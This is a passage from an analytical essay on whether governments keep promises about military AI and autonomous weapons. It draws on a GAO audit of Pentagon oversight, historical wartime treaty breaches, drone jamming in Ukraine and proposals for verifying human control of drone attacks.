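An owner can correct a decline in performance only if somebody is watching for it. The best public evidence on whether anyone in the Pentagon will be watching is an audit that GAO published on 14 October 2026. GAO surveyed ten Pentagon components, including the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Cyber Command, and an official from each answered questions about one AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, software that carries out a series of steps by itself.

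EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment, while the rest said that someone would. Nine components had set up, or begun to set up, oversight bodies in their guidance, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities. According to Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps also reported that tools for responsible AI were not available on classified systems, where some of the most sensitive work presumably takes place.

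These answers are weak evidence about the Pentagon as a whole. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, and officials thought the real number was probably higher. GAO warns against generalising from ten. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, three answers of "don't know" would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 7% and 65%. An answer of "don't know" also leaves open the possibility that there will be monitoring. The survey ran from June to August 2025, before Hegseth's strategy, so it can't show what the strategy has changed.

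Still, the people who did not know had helped build the systems, and an officer who inherits one fifteen years from now will probably know less.

The audit's findings on staff bear more directly on how long a promise lasts. Only three of the ten posts for responsible AI were filled, and officials did not expect to hire for the rest during a reorganisation. Reorganisation is common in this field. The Pentagon created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 and abolished it in 2022. Its work passed to a chief digital and AI officer, who reported to the deputy secretary until August 2025, when the Pentagon made the office report to the research under secretary. Maven is older than the center and is still in use.

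GAO recommended that the Pentagon address its staff shortage and give the council that coordinates responsible AI a formal charter. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, KJZZ reports. Eight days was hardly long enough to do either. GAO's earlier recommendations on AI staff and cooperation are a better sign of delay, since they were still open in May 2026, according to Bot Mutiny.

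### The odds that a policy lasts

A policy on military AI can be unlikely to last as long as a weapon even if each government is very likely to keep it. Suppose each four-year government keeps the policy with probability 0.9, whatever the others do. A weapon that serves for forty years passes through ten governments, and the chance that all ten keep the policy is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.

| Chance that each government keeps the policy | Survives 8 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 40 years |
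|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 64% | 33% | 11% |
| 0.90 | 81% | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 95% | 90% |

For an even chance of lasting forty years, the policy would need a probability of about 0.93 at each stage.

The 0.9 is invented, and there are too few past cases to replace it with a good estimate. Directive 3000.09 has survived three changes of administration since 2012. If each new administration keeps it with probability 0.9, the chance of surviving all three is about 73%. With a probability of 0.7, the chance is about 34%, so the directive's survival is consistent with either. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI in national security lasted less than two years before Trump rescinded it.

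The calculation also assumes that an abandoned policy never returns, but a later government could restore it. If each government without the policy restores it with probability 0.3, the chance that it is in force after forty years rises to about 75%, while the chance that it has been in force throughout remains 35%. The higher figure is more useful for many purposes, but under the present directive a weapon's approval does not expire, so a weapon that officials approved during a gap could remain in service long after the stricter policy returned.

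Successive governments' decisions are also not independent of one another. A president may keep a policy because his own party wrote it, or drop it because the other party did. Policies may also become harder to drop with age, as officers build careers around them and Congress turns parts of them into law. In that case a policy is most at risk in its early years, and the constant 0.9 is too pessimistic about the later ones.

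The calculation understates the risk of neglect. A policy can stay in force on paper after the people who should carry it out have left and not been replaced. The Pentagon's responsible-AI plan remains in force in this way, with seven of the ten posts empty.

Some promises also need to last much less than forty years. In the earlier example, fielding a flawed system instead of waiting two years is worthwhile only if the army corrects it within five years. The promise to correct it has to survive one change of government, or at most two. With the same 0.9 chance of surviving each change, it has at least an 81% chance of lasting long enough, far better than the odds for an open-ended promise to keep the system under control for as long as it is in service.

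### Drones that last for months

A defender of the promises can object that the B-52 is the wrong comparison. Many of the AI weapons armies are now buying are cheap drones, which they use up within months. When Hegseth announced his new command for autonomous warfare, he compared such drones to the English longbows that beat French knights at Agincourt in 1415. The command's mission, according to the memo Vincent obtained, is to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" and to adapt them.

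A high rate of loss makes revision much easier. Suppose an army has 10,000 drones with faulty software, uses up 2,000 a month and replaces them with corrected ones. If units use the oldest first, the last faulty drone is gone after five months. If they take drones from the depot at random, about a quarter of the stock is still faulty after six months and about 7% after a year. The government that promised the correction would probably still be in office when the work was finished. The army would not have to recall anything or find a substitute, and it could buy from another supplier if one closed.

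This objection defeats much of the sceptic's third premise for drones in a war like Ukraine's. It is weaker in peacetime, when armies store most of their drones. If the same army flew only 100 of its 10,000 drones a year in training, it would take a century to use them up. Engineers can update drones in storage, but somebody has to pay for opening the crates, installing the new version and testing a sample.

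Even in wartime, replacing a drone does not necessarily replace its software. An army saves money by using one vehicle-recognition program in several kinds of drone and carrying it over to the next kind it buys. The Aegis combat system similarly outlasted the cruiser Ticonderoga. If a shared program has a fault, each new drone leaves the factory with it. But sharing also lets engineers who find the fault correct it everywhere at once.

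The data can outlast the program. Suppose an army trains its first model on a million labelled pictures, then expands the collection by a tenth for each new generation of drones without removing anything. After five additions, the original million still make up about 62% of the collection. If the people who labelled those pictures marked a common type of civilian van as a military vehicle, the fifth new model may learn the same mistake. Target databases have the same weakness. US forces reportedly struck the Iranian girls' school because of out-of-date data, and newer aircraft using the same target list would have struck it too.

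An operator who has learned over hundreds of flights to accept whatever target the software proposes will probably do the same with the next drone and teach recruits to do it. Hawley found that similar errors persisted among Patriot crews years after the Army had changed the system and its procedures.

A single headquarters for drones could deal with some of this by deciding which pictures to keep and retraining every service's software when somebody finds a labelling mistake. The milestones Vincent lists for the new command cover guidance to the forces, careers in robotics, legal powers and the choice of a commander, but not training data.

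## Wartime pressure to withdraw

War may lead a government to abandon its own promise while it is still in office. The sceptic's fourth premise is that the gain from breaking a promise peaks in war, and the earlier model predicts the same. Governments have made promises about weapons for more than a century, so there is a record of how they acted in wartime.

### Submarines after Pearl Harbor

German submarines sank merchant ships without warning in the First World War, and Britain and the United States insisted that this was illegal. At the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, advisers to the American delegation wrote that their country "would never desire its navy to undertake unlimited submarine warfare". They expected the public's sense of fair play to bring down any administration that tried it. The conference's treaty on submarines never took effect, because France and then the other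 signatories did not ratify it. Governments agreed on similar rules in 1930 and extended them without time limit in a 1936 protocol. *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, by Mallison and Mallison, reproduces the text.

Under the protocol, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship before putting the passengers and crew in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as safe only if land or another vessel was close enough. These rules are far more precise than anything in the Political Declaration. But a submarine has no room for a second crew, and one that surfaces to stop an armed ship may lose the fight, so a captain who obeyed would have had to let most ships go. The Nuremberg judges accepted that consequence after the war, holding that a commander who could not rescue the crew should let the ship pass "harmless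 before his periscope" (judgment as reproduced on PHDN, a French history website).

Germany wrote the protocol into the code it gave its submarine commanders, but by 17 October 1939, about six weeks into the war, it had ordered them to attack all enemy merchant ships without warning. The US Navy ordered "Unrestricted Air and Submarine Warfare" at 5:52 p.m. Washington time on 7 December 1941, about four and a half hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor began, according to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, issued the order after a short meeting with President Roosevelt, and according to a book review from the Naval Submarine League, there is no evidence that they discussed the policy. Admiral Thomas Hart had given a similar order hours earlier.

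Joel Ira Holwitt, the American submarine officer whose book these reviews discuss, calls unrestricted submarine warfare "specifically and unambiguously illegal" (quoted in Navy Reads, 2016). He also shows that the policy was not only a reaction to Pearl Harbor, a point StrategyPage's *Book Review* finds convincing. Naval officers had developed the strategy before the attack. A foreign government that trusted the American signature of 1936 would therefore have been misjudging the United States even in peacetime.

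The Mallisons defend the practice. Merchant ships in both world wars sailed in convoys, carried guns and sometimes had orders to attack submarines, so the Mallisons argue that they were effectively warships and submarine captains could lawfully sink them on sight. The protocol left room for this argument because nobody had defined a merchant ship. An Italian delegate had asked for a definition at the Washington conference, and the American Elihu Root replied that no term in international law "had been better understood". The argument has some force in the Atlantic, where the two sides had been shooting at each other for two years. It explains the American order less well, since Stark issued it on the first afternoon of the war, before he could have seen how Japanese merchant ships would behave.

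No country suffered much for breaking the protocol. The Nuremberg judges found that Karl Dönitz, who had commanded Germany's submarines, had violated it, but they did not base his sentence on this. They cited a British order of 1940 to sink all vessels at night in the Skagerrak, and Admiral Chester Nimitz's statement that American submarines had waged unrestricted war from the first day. By the end of the war, most of Japan's merchant fleet had been sunk. In the model's terms, the gain from breaking the protocol was very large and the expected loss was close to zero. Neither Germany nor the United States had withdrawn from the protocol, which is still technically the law, according to the Naval Submarine League's reviewer.

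### Leaving the landmine treaty

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty (the Ottawa Convention) forbids members to use, make, store or transfer antipersonnel mines. In 2025, five members gave notice that they were leaving, the most ever to quit a humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026). All five border Russia, which never joined. The dates come from Human Rights Watch (2025) and the mine-clearing charity MAG.

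| State | Gave notice | Exit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Their governments cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and they seem to intend to use their new freedom. The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to acquire almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the convention on cluster munitions, in March 2025, citing the same reason. None of these countries was at war when it left. Both treaties allow members to leave, so these countries broke no promise. But other governments had relied on their commitments for years, and those commitments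 ended when the danger they were written for came closer.

The landmine treaty has a clause meant to stop members from leaving in the middle of a war. Under Article 20, a withdrawal takes effect six months after a state gives notice, but if the state is at war at that point, it remains a member until the war ends.

President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to withdraw Ukraine from the Ottawa Convention on 29 June 2025. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) notes that this made Ukraine the first state to refuse its obligations under the treaty during a war. But under Article 20 the withdrawal could not take effect until the fighting was over. Parliament voted instead to suspend the treaty until Russia's aggression ends, with 299 deputies in favour, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel. Ukraine then notified the UN that the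 suspension had begun on 17 July.

Zelensky argued that Russia used antipersonnel mines "extremely cynically" and that Ukraine needed at least parity (quoted in Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine passes bill to withdraw from anti-personnel mine ban treaty*). The foreign ministry added that Ukraine could not have foreseen its situation when it joined the Ottawa Convention and that the treaty now restricted its right to self-defence (Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025)). Ukraine's legal argument was that circumstances had fundamentally changed, which the general law of treaties sometimes accepts as a reason to suspend a treaty. Ukraine said it had joined relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

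A legal analysis by Human Rights Watch (2025) rejects this, because members undertake never to use mines "under any circumstances" and a state that joins a weapons treaty can foresee that it may one day be at war, whoever the enemy is. Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, mostly agrees in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), but is less certain. He writes that no international tribunal has accepted a plea of fundamentally changed circumstances since the present rules came into force, but that an invasion on this scale could arguably qualify. Even then, Ukraine would have had to follow a procedure involving the other members, so it could not suspend the treaty simply by announcing it.

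The UN's disarmament office left the dispute to the treaty's members, according to Responsible Statecraft. Norway, Switzerland, Austria and several others objected formally. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that the members concluded at their annual meeting in December 2025 that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and that Ukraine is still bound by it. Ukraine has carried on regardless, and Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) describes it as having acquired, produced and used newly made mines, including types that drones drop.

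Ukraine used mines despite the clause, but the clause denied it a lawful way out and led other governments, including some of Ukraine's supporters, to object publicly. Ukraine will also still be a member when the war ends, with a duty to destroy the mines it has made, and no future parliament will have to vote to rejoin. That could matter a great deal to the people who will live near the minefields.

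The clause may also have hastened the other five exits. If Russia had attacked Estonia in November 2025, Estonia's notice would still have been a month from taking effect, and the treaty would have bound it for the whole war. A government that fears an invasion and thinks it may want mines therefore has a reason to leave early. Kolb also worries that some states may decline to join such treaties in case a war catches them at a disadvantage. However, Lebanon joined during a conflict, and 162 countries remain members. Still, some states will probably reject any rule that would bind them in wartime.

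### Why armies held back gas

The best-known promise that held was the promise not to use poison gas. Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had ratified the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons in war, though several members reserved the right to retaliate in kind. All three countries held stocks of gas during the Second World War, but apart from a few small or disputed incidents, none of them used it on the battlefields of Europe, even when facing defeat. Germany murdered millions in gas chambers in the same years, so its restraint in battle can hardly have come from compassion.

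Historians usually cite fear of retaliation as the main reason Germany did not use its nerve agents in the Second World War. By the later years of the war, Allied bombers could reach any German city. The Allies had no nerve agents, but Hitler's advisers told him they probably did, a mistake that may have saved a great many lives.

Armies were also unprepared to use gas. Gas slows the troops who use it, since they have to cross contaminated ground in masks and protective clothing. The German army depended on fast advances and on horses, which are hard to protect. Britain had little gas at the start of the war, when it might have had the most reason to use it against an invasion. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argued in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that military culture mattered more than fear or law. On his account, armies that did not see gas as part of their way of fighting did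 not prepare to use it.

The influence of leaders' views is harder to judge because those views differed. Roosevelt detested gas and promised in 1943 that the United States would use it only in retaliation, but Churchill was much more willing to use it. British commanders planned to use gas on the beaches if Germany invaded in 1940, and in July 1944 Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on German cities. They advised against it, partly because Germany would retaliate. Some writers think Hitler held back from using gas in battle because he had been gassed himself in 1918, but this is hard to reconcile with the rest of his record.

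A rough comparison of Italy and Japan suggests that fear of retaliation restrained the use of gas more than the law or any general distaste for gas did. Italy had ratified the protocol and Japan had only signed it, but both used gas against opponents that could not retaliate with it. Italy used it in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China for years. Both refrained from using it against Britain and the United States, which could have retaliated.

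Three features of gas made that fear effective. Victims and doctors can recognise a gas attack, so a breach is hard to hide. The victim's side can retaliate with gas. Soldiers cannot use gas unless somebody senior has sent it to the front. Accidents could still have upset the arrangement. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship carrying mustard gas in the Italian port of Bari, and the gas killed dozens of people, but neither side treated the incident as the start of a gas war.

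### Morrow's study of the laws of war

A handful of cases can support almost any conclusion, but political scientist James Morrow collected many more. His *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007) covers wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion around 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He split each war into pairs of enemies and scored how each side treated the other on nine subjects, including prisoners, civilians, gas and ships at sea (Morrow and Jo 2006, in *Compliance with the Laws of War*). Germany's treatment of French prisoners in the First World War is one case, and France's treatment of German prisoners is another.

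Morrow's team scored violations from 1 to 4 on both seriousness and frequency, working mostly from historians' accounts. Morrow combined the two scores and sorted the results into four levels. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009), a draft of his later book, gives the totals for the 947 cases with evidence.

| Level of compliance | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Full: no reported violations | 385 | 41% |
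| High: minor violations, or infrequent major ones | 306 | 32% |
| Low: frequent major violations | 195 | 21% |
| None: major violations so frequent that the rule no longer mattered | 61 | 6% |

States thus kept their promises fully or fairly well in almost three-quarters of the cases and broke them badly in the rest, so the premise that promises usually fail in war is too strong. The count somewhat overstates compliance, though. The team recorded a state as obeying the rules on gas if specialist histories mentioned no use, even if the state had no gas, and people who commit atrocities try to conceal them.

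Morrow then used ordered probit, a statistical method for outcomes that are ranked but have no fixed distance between ranks. It estimates how much each factor, such as the type of government or the intensity of the war, changes the chance of a case falling at each level. Enemies influence each other, so he could not simply treat one side's conduct as the cause of the other's. He therefore replaced the enemy's actual conduct with a statistical prediction of it.

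The subject of the rule made the most difference. States kept the rules on gas best and those on civilians worst, with a gap of about one full level. Morrow explains the ranking by who can break each rule. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a civilian or a man trying to surrender, even against orders, but he can use gas only if someone supplies it. When individuals break a rule, the other side cannot easily tell whether their government meant it, and may retaliate for something no government ordered.

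Reciprocity mattered almost as much, provided both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Each side then responded 28% to 162% more strongly to the other's violations than when one or both had not ratified. In over 90% of the paired cases, the two enemies' conduct was within one level of each other. Ratification by itself made little difference except in democracies, where it was associated with better conduct. Democracies that had not ratified a treaty had the worst record of all, and about a third of their excess violations came from aerial bombing, which no treaty covered. More intense wars had more violations.

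*Order within anarchy* (Morrow 2014) adds that violations tend to come early in a war, and the two submarine orders fit this pattern closely. Anyone who expects an army to give up its restraint only when it is desperate may therefore have less warning than they expect.

The study has limits that matter for military AI. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of the book, Chilton notes that nearly every state has now ratified the main treaties, so an enemy can learn less from ratification than before, and that most recent wars are internal conflicts, which Morrow leaves out. States may also ratify the treaties they already intended to obey, so the treaties may not be what restrains them. Posner reads the same evidence more bluntly in *James Morrow, Order Within Anarchy*, arguing that governments obey when it suits them and will break a rule that puts them at a disadvantage even if the enemy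 then breaks it too. The limits on submarine warfare were such a rule for the United States, which had much less merchant shipping to lose to Japanese submarines than Japan had to lose to American ones.

Morrow's findings suggest that a pledge about what drones do when jammed has poor prospects. A headquarters can decide what a drone's software does when the link fails, much as it can decide whether to use gas. But front-line workshops can often change the software too, which makes their position closer to that of a soldier with a rifle. An enemy who finds a burnt-out ambulance also cannot tell whether the drone's software selected it, an operator selected it, or an operator selected something else and could not call the drone back, so it is unclear what the enemy would be retaliating for. The Political Declaration is also not a treaty that states can ratify, and Russia has not endorsed it.

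### Jamming in Ukraine

Ukraine shows how the pressure works, because both armies constantly jam each other's drones. A jammer broadcasts noise on the frequencies a drone receives. In open air a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance, so the jammer has the advantage near its own side's troops. If the operator is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the jammer is 20 times closer and its signal reaches the drone 400 times as strongly. A drone that dives towards a vehicle also drops behind trees and buildings that block the operator's signal. The link is thus most likely to fail in the last few hundred metres, when an operator would most want to call off a mistaken attack.

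Drone makers have tried three main remedies for jamming. They switch to a new frequency, which works until the enemy finds it. They attach the drone to its operator by a thin fibre-optic cable, which nobody can jam. They also add software that finishes the attack by itself. The operator marks a vehicle on the video screen, and the software keeps it in the middle of the picture and steers the drone towards it, even if the radio stops working.

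As with the loitering munitions described earlier, nobody can recall such a drone once the link fails. At 100 km an hour, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a driver raised a white flag in that time, the drone would still hit him. The next step is software that lets a drone look for a target itself, as the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia may have done.

The best public figures on scale date from early 2025 and are becoming outdated. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, estimated then that 60% to 80% of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, partly because of jamming. In a CSIS study the following month, Kateryna Bondar put the success rate of ordinary drones at 10% to 20% and that of drones with software guidance at about 70% to 80%. She found that about 10,000 of the nearly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024,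 or about one in 200, had AI. That share has very probably grown since, but armies and manufacturers both have reasons to misstate the numbers.

At the midpoint of each range, 100 ordinary drones hit 15 targets and 100 drones with software guidance hit 75. An officer who gave up the software to keep the ability to recall would lose 60 of those 75 hits and need five times as many drones, and probably more operators, to make up for it. Few officers in a war for national survival would agree to this, and it is not obvious that they should.

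Fibre-optic drones are the best argument against treating the shift to autonomy as inevitable, because their cable defeats jamming and keeps a person in control until impact. The Russian and Ukrainian armies have both used them widely since 2024. But the cable adds weight, limits range and snags on trees, and each operator can fly only one drone at a time, so armies short of people have a reason to prefer software even where jamming is not a problem.

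Ukraine has nevertheless endorsed Pathways to Action, the 2026 REAIM document, and is on the Spanish Foreign Ministry's list of supporters. Of the five countries that left the landmine treaty, only Finland is on that list. Ukraine's endorsement is probably not hypocritical, because the document has no clause on switching systems off and Ukraine could endorse it without changing any of its drones. A pledge that Ukraine can keep in these conditions may be worth having, but it does not reassure anyone worried about the last 500 metres.

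### The American targeting doctrine

The United States has not had to choose under such pressure, but its planners expect to. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures that all the services follow for choosing targets. The document is unclassified but not public, and Bloomberg obtained it and reported on it in June, in an article that NDTV republished. The previous edition dated from September 2024, and the latest public edition is from 2018.

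The doctrine's new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", in which a person initiates each action, and looks ahead to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war and the progress of America's adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". Elsewhere the doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. Citing moral and legal dilemmas, it calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them.

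The doctrine justifies changing the human role by the enemy's speed, which is close to the reasoning behind the submarine order. But the Pentagon has written this reasoning into peacetime planning, years ahead, so a foreign government that sees the text can take it into account. The passages don't order anyone to field an autonomous weapon, and military planners write about many futures that never arrive. Directive 3000.09 already allows such weapons after senior review.

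Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets". The second claim may be accurate if the official did not count older automatic weapons such as Phalanx. Neither claim is a promise about the future. The official did not say which decisions are critical, and a military that adopted AI-initiated attacks could count only the order to begin an operation as critical. The doctrine's statement and the official's could then both be true.

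### Exit, waiver and reinterpretation

A state can escape a promise about weapons by formally withdrawing from it, using a waiver, or quietly reinterpreting it.

Formal withdrawal is the most honest way to leave a commitment. The five countries that left the landmine treaty announced their decision, gave their reasons and waited six months. Their neighbours had time to adjust, campaigners had time to object, and the treaty's meaning did not change for the 162 remaining members. But leaving openly harms a state's diplomatic standing, and under a clause like the landmine treaty's Article 20, a state cannot leave once war has begun.

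A waiver excuses a particular case while leaving the rule in force. Directive 3000.09 allows one for urgent military need. Ukraine sought a similar exception when it suspended the Ottawa Convention, which does not provide for one. Waivers can be defensible because an official has to sign each one and, in the American case, report it to Congress. But they invite repeated use, since a state at war will regularly have urgent needs.

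A state can reinterpret a commitment without any formal act that outsiders could see, by keeping the text and applying it differently. The Mallisons' argument about merchant ships, for example, leaves the protocol intact but concludes that it covers hardly any of them. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that the laws of war have historically depended on reciprocity, so a state may stop observing some rules when its enemy breaks them. A government can then depart from the rules more openly, saying it is applying the law when it does what the law normally forbids.

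| Form of retreat | Example | What other states see | Easy to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal exit | Finland leaves the landmine treaty | A dated notice with reasons | No, the state must rejoin |
| Waiver | A deputy secretary sets aside senior review | Usually nothing, though Congress should hear of it | Yes, if the waiver ends |
| Reinterpretation | Officials decide that "appropriate" control ends at launch | Nothing, or an argument about words | Yes, but nobody may notice that there is anything to reverse |

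Reinterpretation suits non-binding pledges best. The Political Declaration creates no legal duty, so a government would gain nothing from a waiver or from formal exit, and exit would attract criticism. But the phrase "appropriate safeguards" is vague enough to fit nearly any decision. Suppose an army's loitering munitions abort when they lose their link, and in the third month of a war the army changes the software so that they continue. Its lawyers need only conclude that choosing the area and time limit before launch is now the appropriate safeguard. The government could go on endorsing the Declaration, attending its meetings and describing its munitions as governable.

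Reinterpreting a promise does less damage than withdrawing from it in one respect, because the promise still formally stands when the war ends and officers who disliked the change can appeal to it. But a reinterpretation can also spread. If a powerful state treats a promise of control as satisfied at launch, others can cite that reading, which weakens the promise for every government that has endorsed it.

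Clearer wording would make a promise harder to stretch. Endorsing states could promise, for example, that any munition that loses its link will abort unless a person has already selected its target. An army could not stretch that very far without somebody noticing that the promise had been broken. But the submarine protocol was just as clear, and two navies that stood to gain a great deal from breaking it did so, one within weeks and the other within hours of entering the war. An equally clear promise about drones would probably attract fewer endorsers, and some of those would withdraw when they thought a war was coming.

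## Whether anyone can check compliance

The sceptic's fifth premise is that outsiders cannot check promises about military AI, and none of the pledges provides for inspection. When American submarines ignored the 1936 protocol, Japan knew at once because they were sinking its merchant ships without warning. But a government that promised to make its munitions abort when jammed could break that promise without any outsider noticing. In the earlier model, a modest chance of detection was enough to make a promise worth keeping in peacetime, so it matters whether outsiders have even a modest chance of detecting a breach.

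### Why missiles are easier to count than autonomy

Verification, or checking whether another state is keeping an agreement, works best on large objects that take years to build. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) write in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the British Admiralty saw little need in the 1920s for inspectors to enforce limits on battleships, because it expected to hear of any new one "from one source or another". They credit satellites with a similar role in SALT I, the first US-Soviet limits on strategic arms. Satellites can photograph missile silos, which don't move.

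A drone that attacks only on an operator's command may look exactly like one that finds its own targets. The airframe, camera and warhead can be the same, and only the control software differs. Altmann, a physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, thinks armed forces would never let foreigners read that software (*Verification Is Possible*, 2024). Even if they did, they could load a different version after the inspectors left. If loading takes two minutes a drone, ten technicians can convert 1,000 drones in under three and a half hours, whereas a battleship took years to build.

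A ban on all armed drones would be much easier to check, since inspectors can see bomb bays and the fittings that hold weapons under a wing. But about 40 countries had armed drones by 2024, and Altmann does not expect those countries to give them up. A US advisory commission on AI and national security concluded that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable", though it recommended looking for ways to verify it.

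Some work on autonomy is hard to hide. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) expected powerful new autonomous weapons, such as swarms that attack warships, to need long and extensive testing that other states would probably notice. This is less reassuring now, because Russia and Ukraine test new drone software in combat every day, and a few lines of code that tell a jammed drone to carry on do not need a large programme.

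The promises in the pledges mostly differ from a ban, however, and are partly easier to check. Inspectors verifying a ban on autonomous attack would have to show that a drone has no hidden autonomous mode, which Gubrud and Altmann call "virtually impossible". A drone's owner can show that its off switch works by switching it off in front of inspectors.

### What an outsider would need to see

That demonstration would cover one drone on one day. Confirming a government's promise about its whole force takes more evidence, and each kind of evidence leaves some room for deception.

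| Promise | Evidence that would confirm it | How a state could still deceive |
|---|---|---|
| The system can be switched off | A test of the version in service by an ordinary crew, with and without jamming, and proof that other copies run the same version | Show one version and field another |
| The owner retested it after an update | A dated list of versions, a test report for each, and a record of which version each unit used | Backdate a report, or leave a "minor" update off the list |
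| The owner withdrew it | Serial numbers, and access to the places where the weapons went | Move some weapons to another service, or keep a copy of the software |

Withdrawal is the easiest promise to confirm when the fault is in the hardware, because inspectors can watch workers cut up a launcher. Withdrawal of software is nearly impossible to confirm, because a copy of a discarded program fits on a memory card. The only evidence of retesting is paperwork, which exists only if the owner kept it. Outsiders also cannot get monitoring records from the Pentagon if it never made them.

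### How inspection can endanger the inspected

States could in principle solve most of these problems by letting inspectors see everything, but they rarely do. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a state that wants to be believed can let inspectors in.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and the other may respond with its own build-up or with war. They first ask when the two can make a deal without inspectors, relying on spies and satellites. With some of their symbols combined, the condition is

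δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

Here:

- λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period;
- τ is the chance that the other state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded;
- *k* is the cost of the attempt;
- *G* is how much better off the arming state would be with the new weapons than it would be if caught and punished;
- *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance;
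- δ discounts the next period, as before.

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose δ is 0.9, *S* is 2 and *G* is 5. For a missile programme that costs 0.2 and has a 20% chance of success, the other state needs at least a 24% chance of detecting the attempt. A software project might cost next to nothing and have a 35% chance of success, and the other state would then need at least an 81% chance of detecting it. These numbers are invented, but Coe and Vaynman draw the same general conclusion, that the faster and more reliably a state can arm, the more closely others have to watch it. They add that weapons resembling civilian products are harder to watch.

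Inspectors raise the chance of detecting cheating. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections did no harm, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors also see how well a base is guarded and how much ammunition it holds. Beyond a certain point, the inspecting state would do better to attack using what it has learned than to keep the deal. A deal therefore needs enough openness to reassure one side, but no more than the other can safely allow. If reassurance requires an 81% chance of detection, and the inspected state can safely allow only enough openness for a 60% chance, no inspection scheme will satisfy both.

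Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at his palaces and the Special Security Office. That office hid weapons work, but it also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

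Between the world wars, France wanted inspections before it would limit armies and air forces. Britain refused, partly because inspectors would discover what one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", and France might then stop relying on British help against Germany. The powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces.

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided the problem once, in the 1987 treaty that eliminated their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them itself because Soviet inspectors would see its stealth technology. The negotiators agreed to continuous monitoring of a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

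The arms races in these cases account for about 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the theory is based on major episodes. However, it relies on what governments said about their own secrets, and some of them exaggerated. By the mid-1980s, Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide waste and incompetence. Altmann notes that officials have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext when they did not want an agreement.

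Inspecting drones carries a clear danger, though, because what an inspector most needs to know is how a drone behaves when it loses its link, and an enemy with jammers needs the same information. Governments would need an equivalent of the missile sensor that shows whether an army obeyed a rule without revealing how its weapons work.

### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann proposed something close to this. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scientists and other experts who want a treaty on autonomous weapons. They accept that nobody can prove in advance that a drone will not attack by itself, and propose checking afterwards that a person ordered each attack. As Altmann describes the scheme:

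1. The control station records what the operator saw, the commands, a view of the operator's hands on the controls, and the identities of the operator and the commander. The weapon records when it fired.
2. Software computes a "hash" of each record. This is a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes a single bit of the record, and nobody can reconstruct the record from it.
3. A "glass box", a device whose design is public, stores the hash and the time. The station also sends its code to the weapon by radio, which shows that the two were in contact.
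4. An international body collects the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, when the records no longer matter to the fighting, the body asks to see some of them, computes the hashes again and compares.

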